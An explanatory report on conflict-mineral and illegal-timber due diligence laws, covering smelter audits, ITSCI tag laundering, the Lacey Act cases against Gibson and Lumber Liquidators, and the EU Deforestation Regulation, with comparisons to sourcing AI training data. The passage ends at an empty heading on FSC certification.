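1. It checks whether its products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. The solder on its circuit boards contains tin, so they do.
2. It makes a reasonable, good-faith inquiry into whether the tin came from Congo or one of the nine countries bordering it. In practice, it sends its suppliers a questionnaire asking which smelters they use. If it has no reason to suspect the region, or the tin came from scrap, it files a short form describing the inquiry and stops.
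3. Otherwise, it carries out due diligence on the tin's source and chain of custody, following a recognised framework such as the OECD's, and publishes a conflict minerals report.

Originally, the report also had to list any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". An industry association sued, and in April 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down this requirement as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, but upheld most of the rule. A government can usually make a company publish plain facts, but the judges thought this label made a company "confess blood on its hands", even if it had only failed to find out where its tin came from. The court reached the same conclusion in August 2015, according to National Law Review. A law that made developers name their data suppliers would probably be easier to defend than one that made them label their models "not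 found to be lawfully sourced".

After the 2014 ruling, the SEC's staff said that companies need not label their products, and that only those that choose to call a product "DRC conflict free" must have their report audited. GAO found that only 7 of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit. The auditor judges only whether the company designed its due diligence according to the framework and did what it described, so a company could pass even if its tin came from a mine that an armed group controls.

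### The rule's status in 2026, and the EU alternative

The SEC's staff weakened the rule further in April 2017 by saying they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skip the due diligence and the conflict minerals report. That was still the position when companies filed in June 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's client note *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). Companies must still make a good-faith inquiry into the minerals' country of origin and publish a short account of it. The staff's statement does not bind the commission, which could in theory start enforcing the due diligence and report requirements.

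Some members of Congress want to end the rule. A House committee approved a repeal bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7085* (2026), and reported it to the full House on 19 March. Congress Docket's *H.R. 7085* (2026), a bill tracker, listed no further action by June. That month, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to terminate, revise or waive the requirements. They cited an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply, and a Rwandan official's complaint that the rule had produced an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one.

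Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?* explains that the president can waive the rule for up to two years on national security grounds. The law allows termination only once armed groups no longer take part in the trade and benefit from it. Neither a waiver nor a repeal has followed.

The EU's minerals regulation has applied since January 2021 and covers companies closer to the mine in the supply chain than the US rule does. It applies to importers of the ores and metals above set yearly volumes, including smelters based in the EU, but not to companies that import finished phones. It covers conflict areas anywhere in the world, so it gives buyers less reason to avoid central Africa in particular. Importers must carry out due diligence to the OECD's standard, and national authorities check their records, whereas the US rule relies on the public to read the reports.

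### What manufacturers found out

GAO examined a random sample of 100 reports filed in 2023, the latest year for which it has published figures. Almost all the companies made the first inquiry, and 94% went on to do some due diligence. The percentages are accurate to within about ten percentage points.

| What the company concluded about its minerals | After the first inquiry | After due diligence |
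|---|---|---|
| May have come from Congo or a neighbouring country | 47% | 33% |
| Did not come from there | 15% | 0% |
| Came from scrap or recycling | 1% | 0% |
| Could not determine | 33% | 62% |
| No clear answer | 4% | 5% |

Companies were less certain after investigating further, probably in part because the first inquiry only has to produce a reason to believe something about the minerals' origin, while due diligence means looking for the actual source. The questionnaires are also unreliable. Suppliers often list the smelters behind everything they sell, so a headphone company that asks about one circuit board may get the names of smelters that had nothing to do with that board. Of the companies that surveyed suppliers, 42% reported that some suppliers had not answered. Smelters also treat the countries they buy from as a trade secret.

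Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of that 15% said the minerals had not. The results have not clearly improved over time. The share of companies unable to confirm a source after due diligence was 67% in 2015, according to GAO (2016), and 53% in 2022, according to Kavanagh. It rose to 62% in 2023, but the rise may be only sampling error.

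All of these companies complied with the rule, because "we could not determine" is an acceptable answer. If a law made data buyers disclose what they know about consent, hundreds of developers could easily report, in the same way, that their vendors had not told them. The reports have still helped indirectly. Companies told GAO that having to file gave them a reason to demand information from suppliers, and some stopped using smelters that would not accept an audit.

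### Why auditors go to the smelter

Congo has an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these minerals, many of them remote and dangerous to visit, and thousands of companies use the metals. The ore passes through a few hundred smelters and refiners, which makes smelting the choke point in the supply chain. Smelting is also the last stage at which the ore arrives in lots with papers listing the mines it supposedly came from, although traders may already have mixed it. A smelter melts many lots together, and afterwards no practical test of the metal can show which mines supplied it.

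The main audit programme is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), run by an industry group, the Responsible Minerals Initiative. An independent auditor examines how a smelter manages its purchasing, which suppliers it bought from, what documents came with the ore and how it responded to any warning signs. The auditor can also compare the weight of metal bought and sold. If a smelter bought ore containing 30 tonnes of tantalum and sold 40 tonnes of tantalum, it must have had another source or an undeclared stock.

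Smelters that meet the standard go on a list, which manufacturers compare with the names their suppliers gave them. One audit can serve every company that uses a smelter's metal, which saves a great deal of work. In 2023, 79% of filers used data from RMAP or a similar programme.

The programme is voluntary, and some smelters have left it. They argue that the SEC rule does not cover many of their direct customers. One person in the industry told GAO that manufacturers may also be pressing smelters less than they used to. A more basic weakness is that an auditor at a smelter in Asia learns about a Congolese mine from documents, which are only as reliable as the people who filled them in at the mine.

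### How ITSCI tags a bag of ore

The tin and tantalum industries set up a scheme called ITSCI in 2010 to produce those documents. State mining agents do most of the tagging in Congo and Rwanda, and a typical bag of coltan moves through the scheme like this:

1. **At the mine.** Inspectors have already approved the mine as free of armed groups and child labour. The miners fill a bag, and a state agent weighs it, fastens a mine tag with a unique number to it, and writes the number, weight, date and mine in a logbook.
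2. **At the trader's depot.** A trader buys bags from several mines and may clean the ore or combine it. An agent cuts off the mine tags, seals the new bags with trader tags, and records which old numbers went into which new ones.
3. **At the exporter.** The exporter checks the tags and weights against the logbooks, prepares the ore for shipment and lists the tag numbers for each lot. The government issues an export certificate.
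4. **At the smelter.** ITSCI has copied the logbooks into a database, so the smelter can follow the numbers back to a mine and show the result to its RMAP auditor.

ITSCI also collects reports of incidents, such as a militia visiting a mine or an agent taking a bribe, and follows them up.

A tag on a bag doesn't prove where the ore inside came from. An agent with spare tags can sell them, and a trader can fill a tagged bag with ore from somewhere else. An approved mine that produces little is especially useful to a smuggler, because its unused tags can cover ore from a mine that could never pass inspection. The voice-data vendor that fills out an order with podcasts is similarly using its consent forms to cover recordings they weren't signed for.

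Mine inspections are also incomplete. A Congolese official told GAO that teams had visited only about two-thirds of the country's hand-worked mines between 2017 and 2021. Control of a mine may also change long before inspectors return.

### The ITSCI Laundromat

The campaign group Global Witness sent researchers to more than ten mining areas and interviewed over 90 people for its report *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022). In North and South Kivu, the provinces with much of the fighting, it found ITSCI tags on ore from mines that had never been approved, including some that armed groups occupied. The tags attributed the ore to approved mines nearby.

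ITSCI said in Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence* that it does not tolerate laundering and that "we refute any such allegation entirely". It added that it had recorded 1,300 incidents in 2021 and encouraged people to resolve them, and that under the OECD's guidance, a scheme in a war zone is expected to encounter such risks. Global Witness' *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) replied that ITSCI had not contested the substance of the allegations.

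ITSCI reasonably argues that a scheme with no incidents would be more suspicious than one with 1,300. But the number of incidents is weak evidence of how much smuggled ore left with valid tags. To find out, someone would have to compare each mine's tagged output with what its diggers could have produced, and publish the result.

### Coltan from Rubaya

The best test so far is Rubaya, a group of mines in North Kivu that produces about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23 has controlled it since April 2024 and collects about $800,000 a month in illegal taxes, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC/Rwanda*. No mine in that position could pass an inspection, so Rubaya's coltan should have become almost impossible to sell to a careful buyer.

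Experts who report to the UN Security Council had already said in December 2023 that due diligence had collapsed in the surrounding territory. In June 2024 they added that M23 and other groups controlled the mineral trade there and that smugglers were taking some of the ore to Rwanda, whose recorded tantalum exports had grown by 50% in 2023. At the end of 2024 they estimated that at least 150 tonnes of Rubaya coltan had crossed the border and been mixed with Rwandan ore.

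Global Witness traced the ore further in *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) and puts the smuggled total at over 2,000 tonnes, according to a summary published by allAfrica (2026). Rwanda requires exporters to trace their minerals, and until early 2025 every major coltan exporter there belonged to ITSCI, according to a passage of the report reposted by Witness Radio. Once Rubaya coltan has a Rwandan mine tag, its paperwork lists a peaceful country as its origin. Global Witness concluded that smugglers launder a large share of their coltan through ITSCI, and that some has probably also entered a rival scheme, Better Mining. In September, Amnesty International accused M23 of abusing miners and trafficking gold and coltan to Rwanda, in a statement carried as allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

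The smelters had passed their audits. Global Witness thinks the coltan may have reached products from Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and others, but nobody can identify Rubaya's tantalum inside a capacitor. In its filing for 2025, quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple said it found "no reasonable basis for concluding" that any smelter in its supply chain had financed or benefited armed groups. Apple says it considered audits, traceability schemes and independent reporting. Its finding does not rule out that some smelters did so without leaving evidence Apple thought sufficient.

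European importers have the same problem. *De Rubaya à Bruxelles, la filière opaque du coltan étiqueté « Rwanda »* reports that coltan from Rubaya has led Amnesty to also challenge the EU over the traceability of its minerals.

People who went to the region and asked questions found much of this fraud, which auditors who only checked documents missed. In May 2024 an industry association alerted smelters to the UN experts' findings, so by then a smelter could have known that a Rwandan tag was no longer good evidence. Rwanda's export figures were also a useful warning, and checking them required no travel. A data buyer should be similarly suspicious of a contractor whose output suddenly rises by half with no sign of new hiring.

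### Effects on violence and on miners

Researchers have mostly found that the US law made violence worse, at least at first. Buyers began to avoid the region soon after Congress passed the law, and Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Many miners lost their income long before any company filed a report.

GAO compared the territories the law was most likely to affect with others in eastern Congo, before and after July 2010, using monthly records of violence from 2004 to 2022. It controlled for mineral prices, rainfall, earlier violence and lasting differences between territories. It found no sign that the law had reduced violence. In affected territories with gold mines, a violent event in a given month became 43% to 95% more likely. Gold is easy to carry, melt and sell in Dubai, so armed groups had good reason to move to it when 3T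 ore became harder to sell. The SEC disputed some of the methods, and the changes GAO made in response did not materially alter the findings.

Academic studies reached similar conclusions. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim's *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017) used the same approach for the years before 2013 and found more looting of civilians. They suggest that armed groups robbed people when they could no longer tax a mine. In *More Legislation, More Violence?* (2018), Nik Stoop and colleagues estimated that in a territory with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more frequent, looting 51% and violence against civilians 28%. Jeffrey Bloem's *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023) found that the probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled through 2016. The number of workers at the 3T mines in his data fell by 42% to 51%, and he argues that unemployed miners had more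 reason to join an armed group.

In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea compared births near the affected 3T mines with births elsewhere, before and after the law. They estimated that infant mortality near the mines rose by 143%, probably because families had less money for food and health care. The exact figure warrants some caution because the effect is so large and the data come from household surveys in a war zone.

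Other evidence is more favourable. Bok Baik and colleagues, in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024), measured changes from 2014, when companies began to file reports. They found that conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of 3T mines but more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. A 2020 comparison of similar mining communities with and without tracing schemes found that households in the traced areas reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, though they did not feel safer.

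The studies may disagree less than they seem to, because those that start in 2010 include the mining ban and the sudden loss of buyers, while the study by Baik and colleagues starts after both. If that explains the difference, the worst damage came from buyers leaving, and the tracing that replaced the boycott did some good around the 3T mines. The studies also agree about gold. The House Financial Services Committee's leaders use the early findings to argue for ending the rule, but those findings do not show that ending it now would undo the harm.

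Something similar could happen with data, on a smaller and much less deadly scale. If a new rule made recorded speech from small contractors in poor countries look risky, the cheapest response for developers would be to stop buying it. People who had agreed to be recorded would lose the work, and developers might turn to scraped audio, whose origin is harder to trace.

### Doe v. Apple

The US reporting rule does not cover cobalt, which is used in rechargeable batteries and comes mostly from Congo. In 2019, former child miners and relatives of children killed in cobalt mines sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla under a US trafficking law. Victims of forced labour can use this law to sue anyone who knowingly benefits from "participation in a venture" and who knew or should have known that the venture used forced labour.

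The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of *Doe v. Apple* in March 2024. The judges accepted that the plaintiffs could sue for damages, but held that a company does not participate in a venture just by buying an unspecified amount of cobalt through a global supply chain. The five companies were ordinary customers and shared no enterprise with the people running the mines. Because the case ended there, no jury considered what the companies knew. The outcome might be different for a buyer that finances a mine or helps run it.

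Under the ruling, distance is a defence, so a company at the far end of a supply chain is fairly safe if it remains ignorant, and it saves the cost of investigating. Data buyers have less protection in copyright cases because they copy the files themselves, as ROSS did. Against a claim that the people recorded were deceived, a distant developer's position might be closer to Apple's.

### What could take the smelter's place in the data trade

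Developers are the companies that most resemble smelters. A developer buys material from many sources and combines it in a process that few firms can afford, and nobody can reliably work out all the sources from the resulting model. An auditor who examined the purchasing records of the ten largest developers would cover a large part of the trade. Companies that build products on those models are in the same position as phone makers, and could refuse to use a model whose developer had not passed an audit. Disclosure laws in California and the European Union already require developers to provide summaries of their data, but they don't require anything like a smelter audit.

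This would help the developer's customers more than the developer, which would still depend on its suppliers' documents, as the smelters did with Rubaya's coltan. There is no single place to check data further up the chain. Hugging Face could refuse datasets without a licence text, but whoever labelled Books3 could easily have added one. Recorded speech has no control point, and a new contractor needs little more than a phone app to start collecting it.

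One of a smelter auditor's best tools is comparing the weights of ore and metal, which can reveal unexplained metal because a tonne of ore can be sold and melted only once. Data auditors have no such check, because a vendor can legally sell the same 10,000 hours of speech to twenty developers and still have all of it. Digital signatures improve on bag tags because nobody can move a signature to a different file without detection, but a dishonest contractor can still sign a stolen recording.

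The weight comparison does work for people's time, which is limited. An auditor could add up the hours for which a contractor paid its speakers and compare the total with the hours of distinct speech it has sold. If the contractor paid for 8,000 hours and sold 10,000, it should have to explain where the other 2,000 came from.

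## Illegal timber: what the Lacey Act and the EU rules demand of importers

Timber law is stricter than the US conflict minerals rule, which lets a company buy any metal as long as it reports what it found out about the source. Importing illegally logged wood has been against the law in the United States since 2008 and in the European Union since 2013, so an importer that doesn't know where its wood came from risks breaking the law. US law punishes companies that deal in illegal wood and leaves them to work out how to avoid it. EU law also requires importers to make specific checks, and skipping them can break the law even if the wood turns out to be legal.

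### How the Lacey Act follows the wood

The Lacey Act began in 1900 as a law against trading in poached wildlife, and Congress extended it to timber in May 2008. It works like this:

1. Somebody takes, transports or sells wood in breach of a law that protects plants. This can be a foreign law, such as a ban on logging in a national park.
2. After that, anyone who imports the wood into the United States, or buys or sells it in US trade, also breaks US law, even if several honest companies have handled it in between.
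3. For many products, the importer must also declare the species and the country where the tree grew. Knowingly making a false declaration is a separate offence.

A Chinese flooring factory can therefore buy a stolen Russian log in good faith, and the boards it makes from that log will still be illegal in the United States. ROSS Intelligence was in a similar position with its memos, because its contractor could not pass on a right to copy that it never had. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that importers find it hardest to comply when wood goes through several stages of manufacture and sale before it becomes the final product.

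The consequences for the importer depend on what it knew. The tiers below combine the U.S. Code's forfeiture rule, its civil penalties (*16 USC 3373*), and the criminal penalties described in the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Lacey Act Offenses*.

| What the importer knew | What it faces |
|---|---|
| Nothing, despite taking due care | Loss of the wood |
| Nothing, but due care would have revealed the problem | Loss of the wood, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation or a misdemeanour conviction with up to a year in prison |
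| That the wood was illegal | Loss of the wood, plus a felony conviction with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 |

The Act combines strict liability for the wood with a due-care rule for punishment. The government can take illegal wood "notwithstanding any culpability requirements", so even a careful importer can lose it. It can take the truck that carried the wood only after a felony conviction, and only if the truck's owner was knowingly involved in the crime or should have known about it. A separate federal law lets courts fine offenders up to twice what they gained, so a large company can pay far more than the table shows.

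The Act does not spell out what due care involves. Importers have had to learn it mainly from two cases.

### Gibson Guitar

In 2006 Madagascar banned the harvest of ebony and the export of unfinished ebony. Gibson, the guitar maker, kept buying Madagascar ebony as fingerboard blanks, the sawn boards that become the playing surface of a guitar's neck. Its supplier got them from an exporter in Madagascar that no longer had authority to ship them.

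Gibson had unusually clear warnings, according to the facts it accepted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gibson Guitar Corp. Agrees to Resolve Investigation into Lacey Act Violations*. In June 2008 a Gibson employee went on a trip to Madagascar sponsored by a non-profit. The organisers told the group that fingerboard blanks counted as unfinished under the 2006 law. The group also visited the exporter that Gibson's supplier used and learned that the wood there was under seizure. The employee reported this to his superiors, but Gibson kept ordering without looking into it and received four shipments between October 2008 and September 2009.

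According to TAG Alliances' *Gibson Settles Charges, But At What Cost?*, federal agents raided Gibson's factories in November 2009 and again in August 2011. In August 2012 the company agreed to pay a $300,000 penalty and $50,000 to a conservation foundation, and to give up its claim to the seized wood, including ebony invoiced at $261,844. In return, the government agreed not to prosecute if Gibson kept to the terms. The agreement also settled an investigation into Gibson's ebony and rosewood from India. The payments and the ebony together come to about $612,000.

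Gibson could still have fallen into the Lacey Act's middle tier if it had let no one go to Madagascar and had never asked about the law, because the 2006 ban was public and a local lawyer could have explained it. Distance from the mines made the cobalt buyers in *Doe v. Apple* safer because the trafficking law covers only those who take part in a venture, whereas the Lacey Act covers anyone who buys the wood.

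Gibson also had to adopt a compliance programme, which Forest Policy's *Gibson Guitar Logging Bust Demonstrates Lacey Act’s Effectiveness* presents as a guide for other companies. Purchasing staff must complete a checklist for each source and take annual training, and they face discipline if they ignore the rules. They ask suppliers for sample documents to see whether these would be good enough, and confirm foreign laws and licences with lawyers or other knowledgeable people in the country. They must also do their own research into risky sources, beyond the checklist. This last requirement is probably the most useful, since a supplier that knows the checklist can prepare answers to its questions.

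### Lumber Liquidators

Lumber Liquidators was the largest hardwood flooring retailer in the United States. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, tracked illegally cut hardwood from the Russian Far East into China and on to a company that admitted to illegal logging and paying bribes. That company said Lumber Liquidators was its biggest trading partner, according to WRI's *$13 Million Fine For Lumber Liquidators Shows U.S. Lacey Act‘s Clout*. Federal agents raided the retailer in 2013.

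The company had its own procedures for avoiding illegal wood and repeatedly failed to follow them between 2010 and 2013, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lumber Liquidators Inc. Pleads Guilty to Environmental Crimes* describes. Its staff had identified most of the warning signs themselves:

- the wood came from high-risk countries, or belonged to high-risk species;
- some suppliers could not document that the harvest was legal;
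- some suppliers had given false information about their products.

Lumber Liquidators employees knew that timber from the Russian Far East had a reputation for corruption and illegal logging, yet the company bought more flooring made from it. In 2013 it imported Mongolian oak cut under a permit that loggers had reused so often that the company alone bought more than nine times the legal harvest. Smugglers in Congo use spare mine tags in much the same way, but an auditor there has to estimate how much a mine can produce. Lumber Liquidators needed only to compare its own purchases with the number on the permit.

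The company also falsely declared Mongolian oak from Russia as Welsh oak, and merpauh, a Myanmar hardwood, as Indonesian mahogany. A laboratory can usually catch this kind of lie by examining the wood, and part of the settlement went towards a device for identifying species at the border.

In October 2015 Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty to one felony, importing goods through false statements, and four misdemeanours under the Lacey Act. It paid $13.15 million, made up of $7.8 million in criminal fines, about $970,000 in criminal forfeiture, $1.23 million for conservation projects and $3.15 million in a related civil forfeiture. The Justice Department called this the largest penalty for timber trafficking under the Act.

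It is still unclear how much the company knew. Mongabay's *US judge accepts plea deal from Lumber Liquidators over Lacey Act violations* (2015) quotes a critic who thought it "had to have known", given how openly its supplier admitted to illegal practices. The company said in a statement carried by Woodworking Network that all four misdemeanours were due-care violations and that none of the charges, including the felony, required deliberate intent. The company is right about what it admitted, and none of its Lacey Act convictions was in the highest tier, even though it had ignored its own warnings for three years. Prosecutors may have doubted that they could prove knowledge, or may have preferred a quick plea. The due-care tier let them punish the company without establishing how much it knew.

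Damage to the company's reputation may have cost its owners more than the fine. WRI reports that by the first half of 2015 the share price had fallen 90% from its 2013 high, though separate allegations about formaldehyde in the company's laminate flooring contributed to the fall.

The compliance plan went well beyond Gibson's. Pillsbury's *Lacey Act Lessons* and Saunders (2015), in *For Lumber Liquidators, Lacey Penalties Go Far Beyond Fines*, list the main conditions:

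- The chief compliance officer must approve each new supplier in writing.
- A trained employee, certifier or outside auditor must inspect suppliers in person.
- Someone must visit medium-risk and high-risk suppliers every quarter.
- The company must test the species of randomly chosen products.
- The risk assessment must consider local corruption, logging bans, the chance that a supplier has substituted one species for another, and whether the price is suspiciously low for the market.

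According to National Law Review, the company also had to pay for three independent audits. If it did not produce an acceptable plan within three months, it had to stop importing hardwood flooring until it did.

Saunders, who worked at the non-profit Forest Trends with timber regulators, thought the plan gave new insight into what officials expect from every importer. Pillsbury's lawyers, who had represented Gibson, were more wary, asking whether the plan was a punishment or an attempt to expand what due care means, and complaining that the term remained "somewhat amorphous". Their complaint is fair, because a plan negotiated with a company that has pleaded guilty does not bind anyone else. But an importer that buys from the same region and has never visited a supplier would now find it harder to argue that nobody had suggested such visits.

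### The EU Timber Regulation

The EU Timber Regulation has applied since March 2013 and divides companies according to their place in the supply chain. An operator is whoever first places wood on the EU market, usually an importer or a European forest owner. It may not sell illegally harvested wood, and it must exercise due diligence in three stages:

1. Collect information on the species, the quantity, the country of harvest, the supplier and the documents showing that the harvest was legal.
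2. Assess the risk that the wood is illegal, taking into account how common illegal logging is in the area and how complicated the supply chain is.
3. Unless the risk is negligible, reduce it, for instance by getting more documents or an independent inspection.

Anyone who later buys and resells the wood within the EU is a trader, and only has to record who supplied it and who bought it. An Antwerp importer of Cameroonian planks would therefore have to investigate the forest they came from, but a furniture maker that bought the planks from the importer would only have to keep invoices.

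Requiring importers to assess risk puts the work on the company that deals most directly with the foreign supplier, so hundreds of later buyers don't have to repeat it. It also makes enforcement easier in principle, because an inspector can act against an importer that has no risk assessment without proving that someone felled a particular tree illegally in Cameroon.

The European Commission's 2021 evaluation found that countries differed widely in how many importers they checked and how heavily they punished breaches. Authorities also struggled to prove in court that wood was illegal under another country's law. Importers kept their due diligence files themselves, so authorities saw them only on request. An importer whose files would not pass inspection could bring its wood in through a country where inspectors seldom asked to see them.

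### What the Deforestation Regulation adds

In 2023 the EU adopted a replacement, the Deforestation Regulation, which covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya, and many products made from them. These can be sold in the EU only if the producer obeyed local law, the land has not lost forest since the end of 2020, and the goods have a due diligence statement or, for some small producers, a simplified declaration. Wood must also have been harvested without degrading the forest.

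The importer has to collect the geographic coordinates of every plot where the commodity grew. Anyone can compare these with satellite images, which do not depend on the supplier's honesty. To make this easier, the Commission has published a ten-metre-resolution map of the world's forests in 2020. The images can show that a plot still has its trees, but not that a shipment came from there. A dishonest exporter could give the coordinates of an untouched forest and ship wood from somewhere else.

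The importer then files a statement in a central EU database and receives a reference number, which customs officers must have before they release the goods. By filing, the importer takes responsibility for the goods' compliance. The database gives authorities a list of importers to inspect, and they can stop a suspicious shipment at the border.

The Commission assigns every country to a risk tier. The tier determines how much checking importers do and how much authorities do under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), which amended the law.

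| Tier | Examples | Importer's work | Minimum share of companies checked each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | All EU members | Collect the information; assess risks only if there is a sign of trouble | 1% |
| Standard | Brazil, Indonesia | Collect the information, assess the risks and reduce them | 3% |
| High | Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | The same as for standard risk | 9%, plus 9% of the quantity of goods |

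These minimums address one of the main criticisms of the Timber Regulation, but they are still low. If authorities chose companies at random, an importer of standard-risk goods would have about a one-in-four chance of being checked at least once in ten years. Authorities choose by risk, so the chance should be higher for suspicious companies. They normally inspect without warning, and can use DNA tests or field visits if they doubt the documents. Anyone can also report a well-founded concern, which authorities must assess. Such reports could be very important, since campaigners exposed much of the wrongdoing at Lumber Liquidators and in the Congolese tagging scheme.

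The law also requires each country to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of a company's annual EU turnover and to allow the confiscation of goods and revenue.

An importer may use certificates, such as those of the Forest Stewardship Council, as evidence in its risk assessment, but it remains responsible if the certified wood turns out to be illegal. Some companies asked for "green lanes" for certified goods, but the Commission has offered only a planned public repository of certification schemes to help importers find useful information.

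### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The law does not yet apply to any shipments because the EU has postponed it twice. The second postponement, in December 2025, came with substantial changes. The Commission had realised that the database would receive far more traffic than expected, and businesses had complained about the paperwork. The original version also required many companies further down the chain to file statements, but now only the first operator has to. The next company keeps the reference number, and later ones record only their suppliers and customers. Large companies still have to register, and if they receive a substantiated concern about goods, they must verify the original due diligence before selling the goods.

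Small and very small producers in low-risk countries got simpler rules for goods they grow themselves. They make a single declaration with an estimate of their annual output, and can give a postal address instead of coordinates.

The amended law applies to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026. Most small companies have until 30 June 2027, but those that deal in products already covered by the Timber Regulation must also comply by the December date. The Timber Regulation ends on 30 December 2026 too, except for wood harvested before 29 June 2023, which it will cover until the end of 2029. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test as palm oil giants risk violations* (2026) reported that the December date still stood.

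The European Commission reviewed the rules again in May 2026 and decided not to propose further changes to the main text. In July it changed the product list, as set out in its notice to subscribers, *EUDR* (2026). It dropped leather, retreaded tyres and other products, and added instant coffee and some palm oil derivatives from 30 December 2027.

Some official guidance may weaken tracing more than the amendments did. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) confirms that one statement can cover several shipments and that bulk traders may list more plots than the goods came from. This is practical when a silo holds soya from two hundred farms, but if one farm turns out to be illegal, the statement will not show whether its soya was in a particular shipment.

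### Effects on illegal trade

It is hard to tell how much the Lacey Act reduced illegal wood imports to the United States, because the housing market collapsed at about the same time as Congress extended the Act to timber, and builders bought less wood of every kind. Some evidence comes from the economist Jeffrey Prestemon, whose 2015 analysis of monthly trade figures found that the 2008 amendment had raised prices and reduced quantities for hardwood lumber and plywood from countries with a lot of suspected illegal logging. Both changes would be expected if importers had become more careful about those sources.

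Forest Policy cites a 2010 estimate by the think tank Chatham House that illegal logging worldwide had fallen by almost a quarter since 2000, and credits laws such as the Lacey Act with much of the decline. But the Act had covered timber for only two of those ten years, so it can't explain most of the drop.

Even a real fall in illegal imports does not mean that loggers cut fewer trees illegally. They may sell the illegal wood at home or to countries that don't check its origin, and send only legal wood to America and Europe. The Commission replies that producer countries are building systems to trace their exports, citing a Forest Trends count of more than 60 government initiatives in at least 25 countries, including one in Ghana that has mapped thousands of cocoa farms. These systems make diversion harder if governments use them for every buyer, but a country could use them only for goods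 going to Europe. When the Commission reviews the rules in 2030, it must by law look for changes in trade patterns that suggest circumvention.

### Objections about cost and small producers

Businesses have objected most loudly to the cost of the Deforestation Regulation. The Commission estimates that the simplifications cut this cost by about 75%, from €8.1 billion a year to €2.0 billion, according to ESG Today's *EU Commission Says Simplification of EUDR Deforestation Law will Cut Costs*. The Commission puts the benefits at around €7 billion a year, mostly from the estimated value of saving 208,000 hectares of forest and avoiding 49 million tons of greenhouse gas. On these figures, the original rules would have cost more than their benefits were worth. The simplified rules would bring benefits worth more than three times their cost, but only if they protect as much forest, which nobody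 can know before they apply. The forest saved would be about 5% of what the seven commodities destroy worldwide each year.

Saunders points out that easily available illegal wood had depressed timber prices for years, and that many buyers were unwilling to pay what legal and sustainable production costs. Some of what importers count as the cost of compliance is therefore the ordinary price of legal wood.

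The objection about small producers is harder to answer. Most of the savings come from the new regime for small and very small producers, which is open only to those in low-risk countries, so it helps a Finnish forest owner but not a smallholder in Indonesia. An importer could switch to a few large plantations rather than collect coordinates from thousands of smallholders. The EU funds training and mapping for small farmers in several countries, which should help the farmers it reaches. A similar rule for data could favour a vendor with a legal department over a small contractor that treats its speakers well but keeps poor records.

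### Applying the timber rules to training data

A Lacey Act for data would make it unlawful to buy or train on data that someone had collected in violation of the laws of the country where they collected it. Lawmakers would have to decide which laws count. The Lacey Act covers foreign laws that protect plants, and the obvious equivalents would be laws on privacy, secret recording and copyright. A rule limited to these might miss data obtained by breaking a private promise, as Lovo allegedly did when it told two voice actors that their recordings were for internal use.

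Forfeiture regardless of fault would work less well for data than it does for wood. Nobody else can use a shipment of ebony once the government seizes it, but if a developer had to delete a dataset, the vendor and its other customers would keep their copies. Forfeiture could also be far too severe. Gibson could lose a batch of fingerboards and go on making guitars, but a developer cannot hand over only the part of a model that came from one batch of recordings. A regulator would have to choose between deleting the files, which would change little, and deleting the whole model.

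Due care transfers more easily to training data. A guide by the conservation groups WRI and WWF suggests asking a wood supplier what its supply chain is, whether it can trace the wood back to the forest, and how much illegal activity there is in the region. A buyer of recorded conversations could ask which contractors collected them, whether each file can be traced to a speaker's consent record, and how often contractors of that kind have recorded people secretly. The buyer could then visit the contractors, as Lumber Liquidators had to visit its suppliers under its compliance plan. A low price would also be a useful warning. If a vendor offers exclusive recordings for less than the speakers would normally earn, someone has probably not been paid or not been asked for consent. A low price is weaker evidence when the recordings are not exclusive, because the vendor can spread the cost of paying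 speakers across many customers.

If the EU's timber rules applied to training data, the first operator's duty would probably fall on the first company to offer the data for AI training in Europe, or on the developer if it bought the data abroad. Companies that build products on the finished model would have to keep little more than a reference number. This would spare thousands of small software firms, but they would not have to check whether the developer's statement was true unless someone raised a concern.

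The closest equivalent to plot coordinates would be a record for each file of who made it, when, and which consent wording they saw. For a scraped web page, the address and date might allow an independent check, since web archives often keep old versions with their licence terms. There is no equivalent of satellite imagery for confirming that a speaker consented. A public database of speakers would also create a privacy problem, so the names would have to stay with the contractor.

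The greatest difference between timber and data is that data does not pass through customs. The EU can hold a container of timber at Antwerp until the importer supplies a reference number, but a developer can download ten thousand hours of speech from a server in another country without any official noticing. The developer can also train the model abroad and let Europeans use it over the internet. An authority would have to start with something it can see, such as the model's release, and demand the purchase records after the developer has already used the data.

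## The Forest Stewardship Council: certification paid for by the certified

The best-known certificates that EU timber importers can use as evidence come from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a membership organisation based in Bonn. Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded it in 1993 so that buyers could recognise wood from well-managed forests. Its tree-and-tick logo now appears on furniture, toilet paper and takeaway boxes, and its certificates cover more than 160 million hectares, according to *FSC General Assembly 2025* (Robinson, 2025). Robinson runs one of the companies that certify forests for the FSC.

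### Who certifies and who pays

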